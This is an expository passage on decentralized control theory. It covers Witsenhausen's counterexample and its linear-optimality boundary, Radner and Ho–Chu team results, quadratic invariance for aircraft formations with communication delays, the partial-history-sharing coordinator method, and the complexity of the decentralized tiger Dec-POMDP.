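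Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem*, proved that rules of this kind are local minima when σ is at least 300 and k²σ² is close to 1, meaning that no small change to the two rules lowers their cost. Some of these minima also have a cost within a constant factor of the optimum. They present the problem as one of coordination between generations, in which a leader's message reaches its followers distorted by time. A leader who cares mostly about coordination should reduce the message to a few well-separated positions.

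Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, interpret the sloping steps in the numerical solutions as a mixture of two designs. When effort is heavily penalized, they propose that controller 1 subtract a fixed amount from positive gaps and add the same amount to negative ones, which makes U₁ a step function and gives X₁ slope one within each step. When effort is lightly penalized, X₁ itself should be nearly a step function, with slope close to zero.

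### How much better could the rules be?

A lower bound on the cost can rule out a much better pair of rules, which a numerical search cannot do. Grover and colleagues derived one from the amount of information that can pass through controller 2's thermometer. If controller 1 uses little effort, X₁ stays close to X₀, so a good estimate of X₁ is also a good estimate of X₀. But noise limits how much information about X₀ a reading can carry, so the effort cost and the error cannot both be made arbitrarily small.

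For the standard numbers, their formula gives a lower bound of about 0.037. The best known rules have a cost about four and a half times as high. Much of the difference may come from the bound being loose, because the formula must also hold for a version of the problem in which X₀ is a long list of independent gaps. Controller 1 can then coordinate its adjustments across the list, which lowers the cost of signalling. For very long lists, Grover and colleagues' bounds determine the best cost to within a factor of 1.3 for all k and σ.

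For the original problem with a single gap, Grover, Park and Sahai proved in 2013 that simple rules come within a constant factor of the optimum for every k and σ. Linear rules have no such guarantee, because Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that the best linear pair can do worse than a rounding rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

When k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear pair has a cost of 1 − k² = 0.9999. If controller 1 rounds X₀ to the nearest multiple of 10, its effort contributes 0.0001 × 100/12, or about 0.0008, to the cost. Controller 2 picks the wrong multiple only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which adds about 0.00006. The total is less than a thousandth of the best linear cost. If k falls and σ rises so that kσ stays at 1, the linear cost approaches 1 and the rounding cost approaches zero.

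### The exact boundary between linear and nonlinear

Witsenhausen's counterexample left open when linear rules fail. Wu and Verdú later showed that for large σ, linear rules are not optimal if k is below about 0.564. The other cases remained open until October 2026, when Lu and Li proved exactly where linear rules stop being optimal (*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, 2026).

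If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal at every effort price. For a larger σ, let q be the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

The boundary is then at

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

If k is at least k_c, the only optimal pair is linear. If k is below k_c, every optimal rule for controller 1 is nonlinear.

| Initial standard deviation σ | Lowest k at which linear rules are optimal |
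|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Every positive k |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| Increasing without limit | Approaches 2 |

At σ = 5, q is about 0.019 and k_c is about 1.98, almost ten times the standard value of k. Effort is weighted so heavily at this boundary that the optimal controller 1 removes only 0.04% of the gap. Linear rules are therefore optimal at this σ only when controller 1 should do almost nothing.

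The proof compares a linear rule with a small change to its treatment of extreme gaps. Suppose controller 1 leaves a fraction α of every gap. For this to be optimal, the marginal effort has to balance the marginal reduction in error, which requires

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)²

Suppose controller 1 moves every gap above a very large number T to the single point cT, and controller 2 estimates cT whenever its reading is close to cT. Nearly all gaps above T lie just above it, so the effort of moving each one adds about k²(c − 1)²T² to the objective. Under the linear rule, effort and error together add about k²(1 − α)T² per gap. The change therefore reduces the amount these gaps add if c is less than 1 + √(1 − α).

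It could also cause mistakes, because an ordinary gap with unlucky noise might produce a reading near cT. These false alarms are negligible, even compared with the rare gaps above T, if c is greater than √(α² + 1/σ²). If any c satisfies both conditions, the linear rule can't be optimal. Lu and Li also proved that if no c satisfies both, the linear pair beats every alternative, including those that have nothing to do with extreme gaps.

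This result corrects two conclusions drawn from numerical work. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering used simulations to argue that, when the initial variance is ten times the noise variance, linear rules are suboptimal however heavily effort is penalized. In fact, linear rules are optimal there once k reaches about 1.95. Telsang and colleagues placed k = 1 and σ = 1 in the region where linear rules are optimal, because the objective value of their numerical solution matched that of the best linear pair to six decimal places. The boundary at σ = 1 is k = 1.57, so the optimum at k = 1 is nonlinear, but its advantage is too small for their calculation to detect.

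### No tame formula

Lu and Li also proved that below the boundary the optimal rule for controller 1 has no simple description, in the sense that it is not *tame*, a term from logic and geometry. A function is tame if it belongs to a system of functions and sets in which every describable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, roots and exponentials are tame, and so are rules assembled from finitely many such pieces. A sine wave along the whole line is not tame, because it crosses zero at infinitely many separate points, and neither is a staircase with infinitely many steps.

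Tame functions cannot oscillate forever, so if a tame rule for controller 1 leaves a gap X₁ whose ratio to X₀ stays bounded, that ratio must approach a limit as X₀ grows. Lu and Li showed that the optimal ratio stays bounded but, below the boundary, keeps swinging between two different levels however large X₀ becomes. No tame rule can therefore be optimal there, or even agree with an optimal rule for all gaps beyond some size.

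The sloping staircases from the numerical searches have finitely many pieces, so none of them is exactly optimal. Wu and Verdú had already excluded rules made of straight segments by a different argument. The new theorem excludes every other tame formula, which helps explain why nobody found an optimal one in almost sixty years.

However, the theorem concerns only the exact optimum and does not imply that simpler rules have a much higher expected cost. At σ = 5, a gap of more than 40 degrees occurs with a probability of about one in a thousand trillion, so an endless pattern beyond that point has almost no effect on the expected cost. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie cite a proof that rules with finitely many levels can come as close to the optimal cost as desired.

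Lu and Li's numerical tests suggest that even the choice between linear and nonlinear rules often doesn't matter in practice. They searched for better rules at 106 combinations of k and σ below the boundary, where the theorem guarantees that a better nonlinear rule exists, but found one at only 39. At the standard numbers, however, the best known rules have about a sixth of the cost of the best linear pair.

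The optimal cost remains unknown below the boundary. Lu and Li conjecture that the complexity of the optimal rules will make it hard to find a lower bound that matches the best achievable cost. Even when X₀ and the noise take only finitely many values, computing the best rules is a hard problem of the kind discussed in the section on the two-agent tiger problem.

### Three controllers in a row

With three controllers, the middle one has to interpret a signal and send another with the same action. Zhu and Başar studied such chains. Controller 1 reads the gap exactly, and each later controller gets only a noisy reading of the gap left by the one before it, without access to the earlier readings. The objective penalizes the effort of every controller except the last.

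They restricted all but the last controller to linear rules and left the last one free to follow any rule. For three controllers with k = 0.2, σ = 5 and noise of variance 1 at each reading, they found three separate local minima:

| Solution | Effort of controller 1 | Effort of controller 2 | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel: controller 1 removes nearly everything | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
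| Defer: controllers 1 and 2 do very little | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Relay: controllers 1 and 2 divide the work | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.492 | 0.901 |

In the relay solution, controller 1 removes about half of the gap, and controller 2 then applies a correction equal to three quarters of its own reading. This solution is best only when the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2 (standard deviations of 4.68 and 5.31). Canceling is best below that range, and deferring is best above it.

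The best rules change abruptly at these two points. As the initial variance passes 21.9, the share of the gap that controller 1 should remove drops from nearly all to about half, even though the plant has hardly changed. A team that keeps making small adjustments to its old rules would stay at the old local minimum, because every path to the better one passes through worse rules. The relay solution is also fragile. It is no longer the best if the team is penalized even 0.011 per squared degree for the gap that controller 1 leaves.

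These results are for the best linear signalling, which still performs poorly. If controller 1 moves the gap to plus or minus h and controller 2 does nothing, controller 3 faces the same task as the last controller in the original problem. The cost is then about 0.365, far less than the relay's 0.901. Zhu and Başar proved that, for chains of any length, linear signalling becomes useless as the initial variance grows, because its cost approaches that of leaving everything to the last controller.

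### Which assumptions make the difference?

Slightly relaxing the assumptions that may make Witsenhausen's problem seem contrived does not make linear rules optimal. These assumptions are that controller 2 acts without penalty and that the controllers cannot send each other messages.

Suppose the cost also includes controller 2's squared effort, with the same weight of 0.04 as controller 1's. Controller 2 then no longer removes its whole estimate, because removing the last part would add more to the cost than it would save. The best linear pair still has a cost of about 0.96, since controller 1 can remove almost the entire gap and leave controller 2 with nearly nothing to do. If controller 1 moves the gap to plus or minus 3 instead, its effort adds 0.40 to the cost, and controller 2's effort and the remaining gap add another 0.38, for a total of about 0.78. The nonlinear rule's advantage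 is smaller than before but still large.

A direct channel has a greater effect, depending on its quality. If controller 2 receives a separate reading of X₀ with noise of variance 1, the best linear pair has a cost of about 0.41. The staircase rules achieve 0.167 even if controller 2 ignores the extra reading, so linear rules are still not optimal. If the noise variance is only 0.1, the cost is just 0.09 even when controller 1 does nothing, so signalling through the room's temperature could reduce it only slightly. A perfect channel reduces the cost to zero.

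Several other changes do make linear rules optimal:

- **A different target for controller 2.** Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear rules are optimal in a family of similar problems if the cost contains no product of the two actions. Witsenhausen's cost includes (X₀ + U₁ − U₂)², which contains the product U₁U₂. If controller 2 had to estimate the original gap X₀ instead of the one that controller 1 left, this term would become (X₀ − U₂)² and the product would disappear. Controller 1 would still signal, by exaggerating the gap so that it stood out from the noise, but a linear rule would be the best way to do it.
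- **Protection against the worst case.** Ajorlou and Jadbabaie report that linear rules do at least as well as nonlinear ones if the team wants to limit the worst possible effect of disturbances of a given size, instead of the average cost.
- **A less variable gap or more expensive effort.** Linear rules are optimal everywhere on or above Lu and Li's boundary.
- **Shared observations.** If controller 2 also receives X₀, the information structure is partially nested, and Ho and Chu's 1972 theorem guarantees that linear rules are optimal.

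Nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones in Witsenhausen's problem because controller 1 can change the quantity that controller 2 has to estimate. A nonlinear rule can move that quantity to values that are easy to tell apart, which a linear rule cannot do. Signalling alone does not explain the advantage, since controller 1 also signals when controller 2 has to estimate X₀ instead, and nonlinear rules have no advantage there.

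## Aircraft in formation: when sharing information makes the problem solvable

In Witsenhausen's problem, controller 2 has to deal with the effects of controller 1's action without the measurement on which it was based. Aircraft flying in formation can face the same difficulty. When one aircraft adjusts its course, the disturbance spreads through the air at the speed of sound and pushes its neighbors, which may not have the measurements that led to the adjustment. But the aircraft can radio those measurements to them. Rotkowitz and Lall (2004), in *Decentralized Control Subject to Communication and Propagation Delays*, proved that if the radio message arrives no later than the disturbance, engineers can find the best linear controllers with standard methods. Two older results about teams help explain why.

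### Teams whose observations nobody can affect

A team is *static* if no member's action affects what another member observes. The two thermostats that each made a single correction were a static team, and the best rule for each was to remove 80% of its own gap. Now suppose the two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. If thermostat 2 removes a share k of its gap, the expected value of that correction given thermostat 1's gap, x₁, is 0.5kx₁, because the expected value of one Gaussian variable given another is a fixed multiple of the other. Thermostat 1's best response is then u₁ = (1 − 0.4k)x₁, which is again a fixed share of its gap. The two rules are best responses to each other when k = 1 − 0.4k, which gives k ≈ 0.71.

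Rules that are best responses to each other can still perform poorly. Witsenhausen's problem has three such pairs of linear rules, and a staircase-shaped rule achieves a lower cost than any of them. Static teams avoid this because their cost is *convex*, which means that the average of two sets of rules never has a higher cost than the average of their two costs. A convex cost has no local minimum other than the global one. The cost is convex for static teams because changing one member's rule doesn't affect what the others observe, so the cost remains a quadratic function of the rules.

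This is the core of Radner's theorem, from *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), a discussion paper that appeared in a journal in 1962. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues summarize the general form as saying that, in a class of static teams with smooth, convex costs, rules that no member can improve alone are the best for the whole team. The Gaussian assumption then makes those rules linear. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general static problem, without such assumptions, is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case.

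### Knowing what the other controller knew

In most control problems, actions change what others observe later, so the problems are not static. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, found a large class of these problems that engineers can turn into static ones. They called an information structure *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action can affect what another observes, directly or through others, the second also knows everything the first knew when it acted.

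Suppose aircraft 1 measures a gap of 6 meters and follows an agreed rule of correcting half of it, so its action is −3. Each unit of this action shifts aircraft 2 by half a meter, and aircraft 2 then measures a gap of 2.5 meters. If aircraft 1 has sent its measurement of 6 meters, aircraft 2 can calculate that the action was −3 and the shift was −1.5 meters. Removing the shift gives 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 meters, the gap aircraft 2 would have measured if aircraft 1 had done nothing.

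The numbers 6 and 4 don't depend on aircraft 1's rule. Aircraft 2 can therefore base its action on them instead of on 6 and 2.5, and the team becomes static. By Radner's theorem, the best rules are then linear in 6 and 4. These rules are also linear in the original readings, because the agreed rule is linear. Aircraft 2 already has aircraft 1's reading, so aircraft 1 has no reason to signal through the air.

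A single controller with full memory is a special case of a partially nested structure. Ho and Chu also considered two coupled systems whose controllers receive each other's readings one time step late. If an action takes one step to reach the other system, the structure is partially nested and linear rules are optimal. If a third system is coupled to the first only through the second, the first controller can wait two steps for the third system's readings, because the third system's actions take two steps to affect the first.

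### Three aircraft and two sets of delays

Rotkowitz and Lall's 2004 example is a line of aircraft, each with its own controller. As an invented illustration, suppose aircraft A, B and C fly in that order, 170 meters apart, and messages between A and C go through B. A disturbance traveling at 340 meters per second takes half a second to reach the next aircraft. Radio waves cover the same distance in less than a millionth of a second, but encoding the measurements and waiting for a free channel add delay.

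| Pair | Disturbance through the air | Radio, first set | Radio, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| B and C | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| A and C | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |

*Convexity of optimal control over networks with delays and arbitrary topology* (Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall, 2010) gives the general result that finding the best linear controllers is a convex optimization problem if two conditions hold. First, the transmission delays must satisfy the triangle inequality, so that a message never takes longer to go straight from one aircraft to another than through a third. Second, for every pair of aircraft, the transmission delay must be no longer than the propagation delay. The aircraft can be of different types, and the designer can score the formation's response to disturbances with any norm, a standard kind of measure of overall size.

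The triangle inequality is a mild requirement in practice. If relaying a message through other aircraft is faster than sending it directly, the aircraft can relay it, and a shortest-path calculation finds the fastest route for every pair. Both sets of radio delays satisfy the inequality.

The first set also meets the second condition. When B's correction disturbs C, C has already had B's readings for 0.1 seconds. The second set fails because the disturbance reaches C 0.2 seconds before the readings that B acted on. The delay between A and C is still short enough, but one slow link is enough to fail the test when every aircraft can use its own readings immediately.

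The layout of the radio network matters as well as its speed. Rotkowitz and colleagues consider vehicles on a square grid that can send messages only along its edges, while disturbances travel in every direction. Messages between diagonal neighbors have to travel along two edges, so data must move at least 1.41 times as fast as the disturbances.

### Why passing the test makes the search convex

*A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (Rotkowitz and Lall, 2006) develops the condition behind these results, *quadratic invariance*, for a wide range of plants. Let K be the table of the controllers' rules, with an entry for how each aircraft's measurements affect each aircraft's actions. Let G be the table of how actions affect measurements through the plant. The information structure determines which tables K are permitted. With the second set of delays, for example,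 the entry from B's measurements to C's actions must have a delay of at least 0.7 seconds. The set of permitted controllers is quadratically invariant if KGK is permitted for every permitted K.

Read from right to left, KGK describes a chain in which a measurement leads to an action, the action changes another measurement, and that measurement leads to another action. B can react to its own reading at once, the resulting disturbance reaches C 0.5 seconds later, and C can react at once to what it measures, so B's measurement influences C's action after 0.5 seconds. The first set of delays permits this because C can already use B's readings after 0.4 seconds. Under the second set, C must wait longer than 0.5 seconds to use them, so KGK falls outside the permitted set.

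In general, write t_kl for the time before controller k can use aircraft l's measurements, and p_ij for the time before an action at j affects measurements at i. The exact test is

t_ki + p_ij + t_jl ≥ t_kl

for every choice of i, j, k and l. Information must never travel faster through the plant than the communication network already allows.

An example with a single controller shows how a change of variables can make a problem convex. The controller reads y = w + u, where w is a disturbance, and applies u = Ky, with K chosen to keep y² + u² small. For w = 1, the cost is (1 + K²)/(1 − K)², which is 0.5 at K = −1 and about 0.91 at K = −19. Halfway between them, at K = −10, the cost is about 0.83. This is above the average of the two costs, about 0.70, so the cost is not convex in K. If we instead describe the controller by its response to the disturbance, u = Rw, where R = K/(1 − K), the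 cost becomes (1 + R)² + R². This is a convex parabola with its minimum at R = −0.5, which corresponds to K = −1.

The same change of variables works for several controllers, with

R = K + KGK + KGKGK + ...

Each term adds another pass through the plant. The information structure limits K, but R is the convenient variable to work with. Under quadratic invariance, KGK and every later term satisfy the same limits as K, so R does too. A similar series gives K in terms of R, so every R that satisfies the limits comes from a permitted controller. The designer can therefore minimize a convex objective over R under the original limits and then calculate K. Without quadratic invariance, the limits on R are generally complicated and curved.

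For an unstable plant, Rotkowitz and Lall's method must also start from a permitted controller that stabilizes the plant and is itself stable. Quadratic invariance does not guarantee that such a controller exists. If every permitted controller leaves an unstable fixed mode in place, none of them can stabilize the plant, and the method cannot be applied.

Under their test, a structure in which each controller uses only its own subsystem's measurements is quadratically invariant only if the subsystems have no effect on one another. Two thermostats that act repeatedly on adjoining rooms fail the test if any heat passes through the shared wall, however little. But the test determines only whether the search is convex. It doesn't measure how much a designer would lose by using simple local rules, which may be very little if the coupling is weak.

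If a disturbance to one aircraft spreads only to those behind it, the formation passes the test as long as each aircraft sends its measurements to all the aircraft behind it. No messages need to go forward.

Witsenhausen asked in 1968 whether the existence of several local minima among linear rules was linked to nonlinear rules performing better. *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* (Rotkowitz, 2008) proved that partial nesting and quadratic invariance are the same condition wherever both are defined. For these LQG problems, passing one test therefore guarantees that the search for the best linear rules is convex and that no nonlinear rule does better.

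The second guarantee can fail for other measures of performance. Rotkowitz cites an example by Stoorvogel in which a nonlinear rule does better than any linear one, even though a single controller has all the measurements. Convex optimization would still find the best linear controller there, but not the best controller overall.

### When the test fails

Failing the test rules out convexity only for the set of permitted responses R. *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis* (Lessard and Lall, 2016) proves that, under mild technical conditions, R is convex only if the structure is quadratically invariant. The result applies to linear controllers under limits, such as delays and missing links, where any sum or multiple of permitted controllers is also permitted.

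The designer ultimately wants the set of achievable behaviors for the whole system to be convex. Lessard and Lall extended the converse to that set under two further conditions. Different control actions must have different effects on the quantities in the cost, and the disturbances must be able to produce every possible pattern of measurements. The usual assumptions of LQG design ensure both.

Without these conditions, failing the test does not show whether the set of achievable behaviors is convex. In one of Lessard and Lall's examples, the same G and permitted controllers fail the test, but the achievable behaviors form a complete disc, which is convex, for one choice of disturbances and cost function, and a nonconvex shape for another. A nonconvex problem can also still be solvable. Witsenhausen's problem fails the test, but linear rules are optimal when effort is penalized heavily enough.

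An engineer with the second set of radio delays can also solve two similar problems that do pass the test. *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (Rotkowitz and Martins, 2011) uses this approach to bound the best achievable cost from above and below. Assuming shorter delays gives a lower bound, because receiving information sooner can't make the best controllers worse. In this example, delays of 0.5 seconds between B and C and 0.7 seconds between A and C are short enough to pass.

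Restricting the controllers further gives an upper bound and a design that the aircraft can use. If C waits 0.2 seconds before using its own readings, all the delays pass the exact test. C then cannot react to the disturbance from B until B's message arrives. If the two costs are close, C loses little by waiting. For delays, Rotkowitz and Martins showed that finding the nearest set that passes is a convex problem. When links are either present or absent, their algorithm finds the fewest links to add, but they have only heuristics for choosing which to remove.

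Slow computers have a similar effect. If B needs 0.2 seconds to calculate its action, the disturbance starts 0.2 seconds later, which gives the message more time to reach C. Rotkowitz and colleagues found that the propagation delay plus the sender's computing time must be at least the pure transmission delay, so in this case a 0.7-second link would meet the condition. The slower computer makes the best rules easier to find, but it does not make the formation fly better.

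### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Quadratic invariance applies to linear controllers. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) presents a method that also covers nonlinear plants and any cost that adds up over time. It doesn't require any controller to know everything another controller knew. The method divides each controller's information into a common part, which all of them have, and a private part.

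Suppose two aircraft hear the same broadcast, which is either "clear" or "turbulent". Each also has a private sensor with two possible readings. Each can climb or descend. A rule specifies an action for each of the four combinations of broadcast and private reading, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules for each aircraft and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules to compare.

An imaginary coordinator that hears only the broadcast can't choose the actions, because it lacks the private readings. Instead it gives each aircraft a *prescription*, a rule that turns the private reading into an action. Each aircraft has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair for "clear" and the best pair for "turbulent" separately, so it compares only 32 pairs. With ten possible broadcasts, the direct search would involve about a trillion pairs of rules, while the coordinator would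 compare only 160 pairs of prescriptions.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because every aircraft receives the broadcast and can calculate the prescriptions itself, then follow the one meant for it. Nayyar and colleagues proved that any set of rules for the original controllers corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

When the controllers act repeatedly, they put some of their past observations and actions into a shared memory. The coordinator uses this memory to calculate the probability of each combination of plant state and private information. It then chooses prescriptions and updates the probabilities when new data arrive. The coordinator thus faces a single-decision-maker problem with incomplete information, for which there are established methods. The approach covers controllers that share everything after a fixed delay, share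 it at regular intervals, or share only their actions. Mahajan and Mannan note that others had already used variations of it for several specific information structures.

The coordinator's problem can still be enormous, because the number of possible prescriptions grows very quickly with the amount of private information. Suppose readings and actions each have two possible values and the controllers share everything after a delay. With a one-step delay, each controller has four possible prescriptions. With two steps it has 256, and with three steps about 4.3 billion, before any simplification. If the controllers share nothing, the coordinator has no data and must choose complete rules for everyone in advance.

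### What the designer has to know

In the example with readings of 6 and 2.5, aircraft 2 could reconstruct aircraft 1's action only because it knew aircraft 1's rule. If aircraft 1 instead corrected its whole gap, aircraft 2 would read 1, subtract the wrong shift and arrive at 2.5 instead of 4. Ho and Chu assume that the team agrees on its rules in advance, and the rules are also chosen together in the convex method. The coordinator can be fictitious only if every controller makes the same calculation and breaks ties between equally good prescriptions in the same way. The next section covers the different problem of design without a common designer.

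The designer also has to know the plant. The test for delays uses only the delays, so an engineer can run it before measuring how strongly the aircraft affect one another, but calculating the best rules requires the full table G. Even the delays can be easy to get wrong. The example assumed that disturbances travel equally fast in both directions, which is reasonable for slow aircraft. If the formation flies at 80% of the speed of sound with A in front, a disturbance from B reaches C in about 0.28 seconds, because C is flying toward it. The first set of radio delays then fails the test too. The general test allows a different delay in each direction, but the engineer has to supply the correct values.

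Ho and Chu warn that partial nesting may not be enough when members have different goals, because they may then have reason to randomize, and knowing what someone knew would no longer reveal what they did. Complete opposition can still be simpler than cooperation. Ho and Chu argue that linear rules are optimal in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, with linear equations, quadratic payoffs and Gaussian noise, even though neither player has the other's measurements. They attribute this mainly to the absence of cooperation.

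Finally, the messages must be accurate. If aircraft 1 reports 8 instead of 6, aircraft 2 infers an action of −4 and calculates an undisturbed gap of 4.5 instead of 4. Small random errors need not do much harm. In Witsenhausen's problem, a second reading with little noise removed most of the cost. Nayyar and colleagues' model excludes deliberate errors, because a protocol fixed in advance determines which data each controller shares, and no controller can choose to withhold or change a reading. An aircraft with its own goal might gain by reporting 8, but none of these theorems covers that case.

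## The two-agent tiger problem: how hard good local rules are to compute

The coordinator method from the last section soon becomes impractical if the controllers share little information. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can find the best local rules for every team problem. One of their best-known test problems has just two agents and two doors.

### Two doors and a tiger

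Two agents stand in a hallway with two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other, with equal chances for left and right. At every step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of what the other hears. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, trace this *decentralized tiger problem* to a 2003 paper by Nair and colleagues, who adapted it from a puzzle for one agent. Both agents receive the same payoff:

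| Actions | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

When either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure return to random positions and both agents hear a random, uninformative sound. The game then continues until a fixed number of steps has passed. The agents can't talk to each other, and Oliehoek and Spaan (2011) add in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that they can't see each other's actions or the payoffs. An agent that is listening therefore can't tell that the other has just opened a door and that the sounds it heard earlier no longer indicate where the tiger is.

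### Two steps by hand

Opening a door at once is a bad bet. Even if both agents open the same one, they get 20 or −50 with equal probability, an average of −15. In a game of two steps they should therefore start by listening, which costs 2. Each then has one hearing, and these are some of their options for the second step:

| Second step | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both listen again | −2 |
| Each opens the left door if it heard the tiger on the right, and otherwise listens | −5.8 |
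| One opens the door that seems safe to it, the other listens | −7.5 |
| Each opens the door that seems safe to it | −12.2 |

If each agent acts on what it hears, both are right 72% of the time. But 25.5% of the time they hear the tiger on different sides, open different doors, and lose 100. The best plan is to listen twice and never open a door, which gives a total reward of −4.

If the agents tell each other what they heard, their reports agree 74.5% of the time, and the tiger is then behind the door they both named with probability 0.97. Opening the other door together is worth 17.9 on average. If the reports disagree, the agents listen again. Sharing raises the value of the second step to 12.8 and of the whole game to 10.8, although neither agent hears any better.

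With three steps and no communication, the best rule is for each agent to listen twice, then open a door only if its two hearings agree. Under this rule the agents open different doors only 3% of the time, and the game is worth 5.19. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) computed the best values without communication for up to six steps. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) reports these values for eight to ten steps. The values with free communication come from treating the team as one agent with both hearings and working backward from the last step.

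| Steps | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | 10.82 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.02 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 22.70 |
| 5 | 7.03 | 26.81 |
| 6 | 10.38 | 35.07 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 47.72 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 53.47 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 60.51 |

Without communication, four steps are worth less than three because the agents can't stop early. If they followed the three-step plan and then listened once more, they would get 3.19. Listening three times and opening a door only if all three hearings agree gives 4.80.

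In *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis let the agents share each observation one step late and calculated a value of about 34.6 for ten steps. The delay removes more than half of the gain that free, immediate communication would bring.

### The general model

The tiger problem is an example of a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. The model has a finite set of states, and each agent has finite sets of actions and observations. One table lists the probabilities of the next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and another lists the probabilities of what each agent then observes. All agents share one reward, which depends on the state and their actions, and they try to maximize its expected total over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. In the tiger problem, the state is the tiger's position.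 *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes another example, in which robots empty an office's trash cans and the state includes each robot's position and battery level and how full each can is.

A rule for one agent is a table with an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had. Over h steps of the tiger problem there are 2^h − 1 such sequences and three possible actions for each, so each agent has 3^(2^h − 1) possible rules. With two steps, that is 27 rules per agent and 729 pairs of rules. The number of pairs rises to about 2 × 10¹⁴ with four steps, 10⁶⁰ with six, and 10⁹⁷⁶ with ten.

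A single agent that received both agents' observations could replace this table with a count of how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right since a door was last opened. Two agents that each receive only their own observations have no equally short summary.

### The complexity ladder

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the problems that such algorithms can solve. NP contains those where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is unknown. PSPACE allows unlimited time but only polynomial memory. EXP allows exponential time, and NEXP contains the problems where an algorithm can check a proposed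 solution in exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

The last row of this table comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), first presented in 2000. The other two rows are older results. All three rows assume fewer steps than states.

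| Who decides | Complexity of finding the best rule | Can a polynomial-time algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | Yes |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Probably not, but nobody has proved it |
| Two or more agents that see different parts | NEXP-complete | No |

Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board. A few rules determine which types of tile may be adjacent, and one corner must have a given type. The puzzle is to decide whether the whole board can be tiled under these rules. The size of a board with a trillion rows can be written in only thirteen digits, which is why the puzzle is NEXP-complete.

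Bernstein and colleagues turned this puzzle into a team problem. The environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent about one of them, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the squares are the same and the answers differ, if the squares are neighbors and the two tiles aren't allowed to touch, or if the tile for the corner is wrong. The agents are sure to lose no points only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the entire board, so anyone who could find the best rules for the team could solve the puzzle. A single agent that saw both squares would have a much easier task, because it would only need two tiles that fit each other, and its answers wouldn't have to be consistent from one round to the next.

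In the tiling game, part of the state is hidden from both agents. In a longer paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that the problem stays NEXP-complete for two agents even if their observations together always reveal the exact state. If the two agents shared their observations, the problem would be on the lowest rung of the ladder, so dividing the information between them is enough to move it to the top.

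This result would hold even if P equaled NP, which would make many famous hard problems tractable in principle. A polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time. NEXP contains all of EXP, and some problems in EXP are proven not to be in P, so no such algorithm can exist. The stronger claim that the worst cases take more than exponential time rests on the unproved assumption that EXP and NEXP differ.

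Oliehoek and Spaan report that the problem is undecidable with an infinite horizon, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

### Settling for nearly the best

Engineers rarely need the exact optimum, but guaranteeing a near-optimal result is just as hard. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that finding rules within a fixed distance of the best value is also NEXP-complete.

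The tiling game makes this plausible. On a board with n rows, each pair of squares comes up with probability 1/n⁴, so a single flaw in the agents' tiling lowers their expected score by only 1/n⁴ points. But if every penalty is n⁴ points instead of one, the same flaw lowers it by a full point. Writing n⁴ takes only about four times as many digits as writing n, so the description stays short. A method that always came within a third of a point of the best value would then reveal whether a valid tiling exists.

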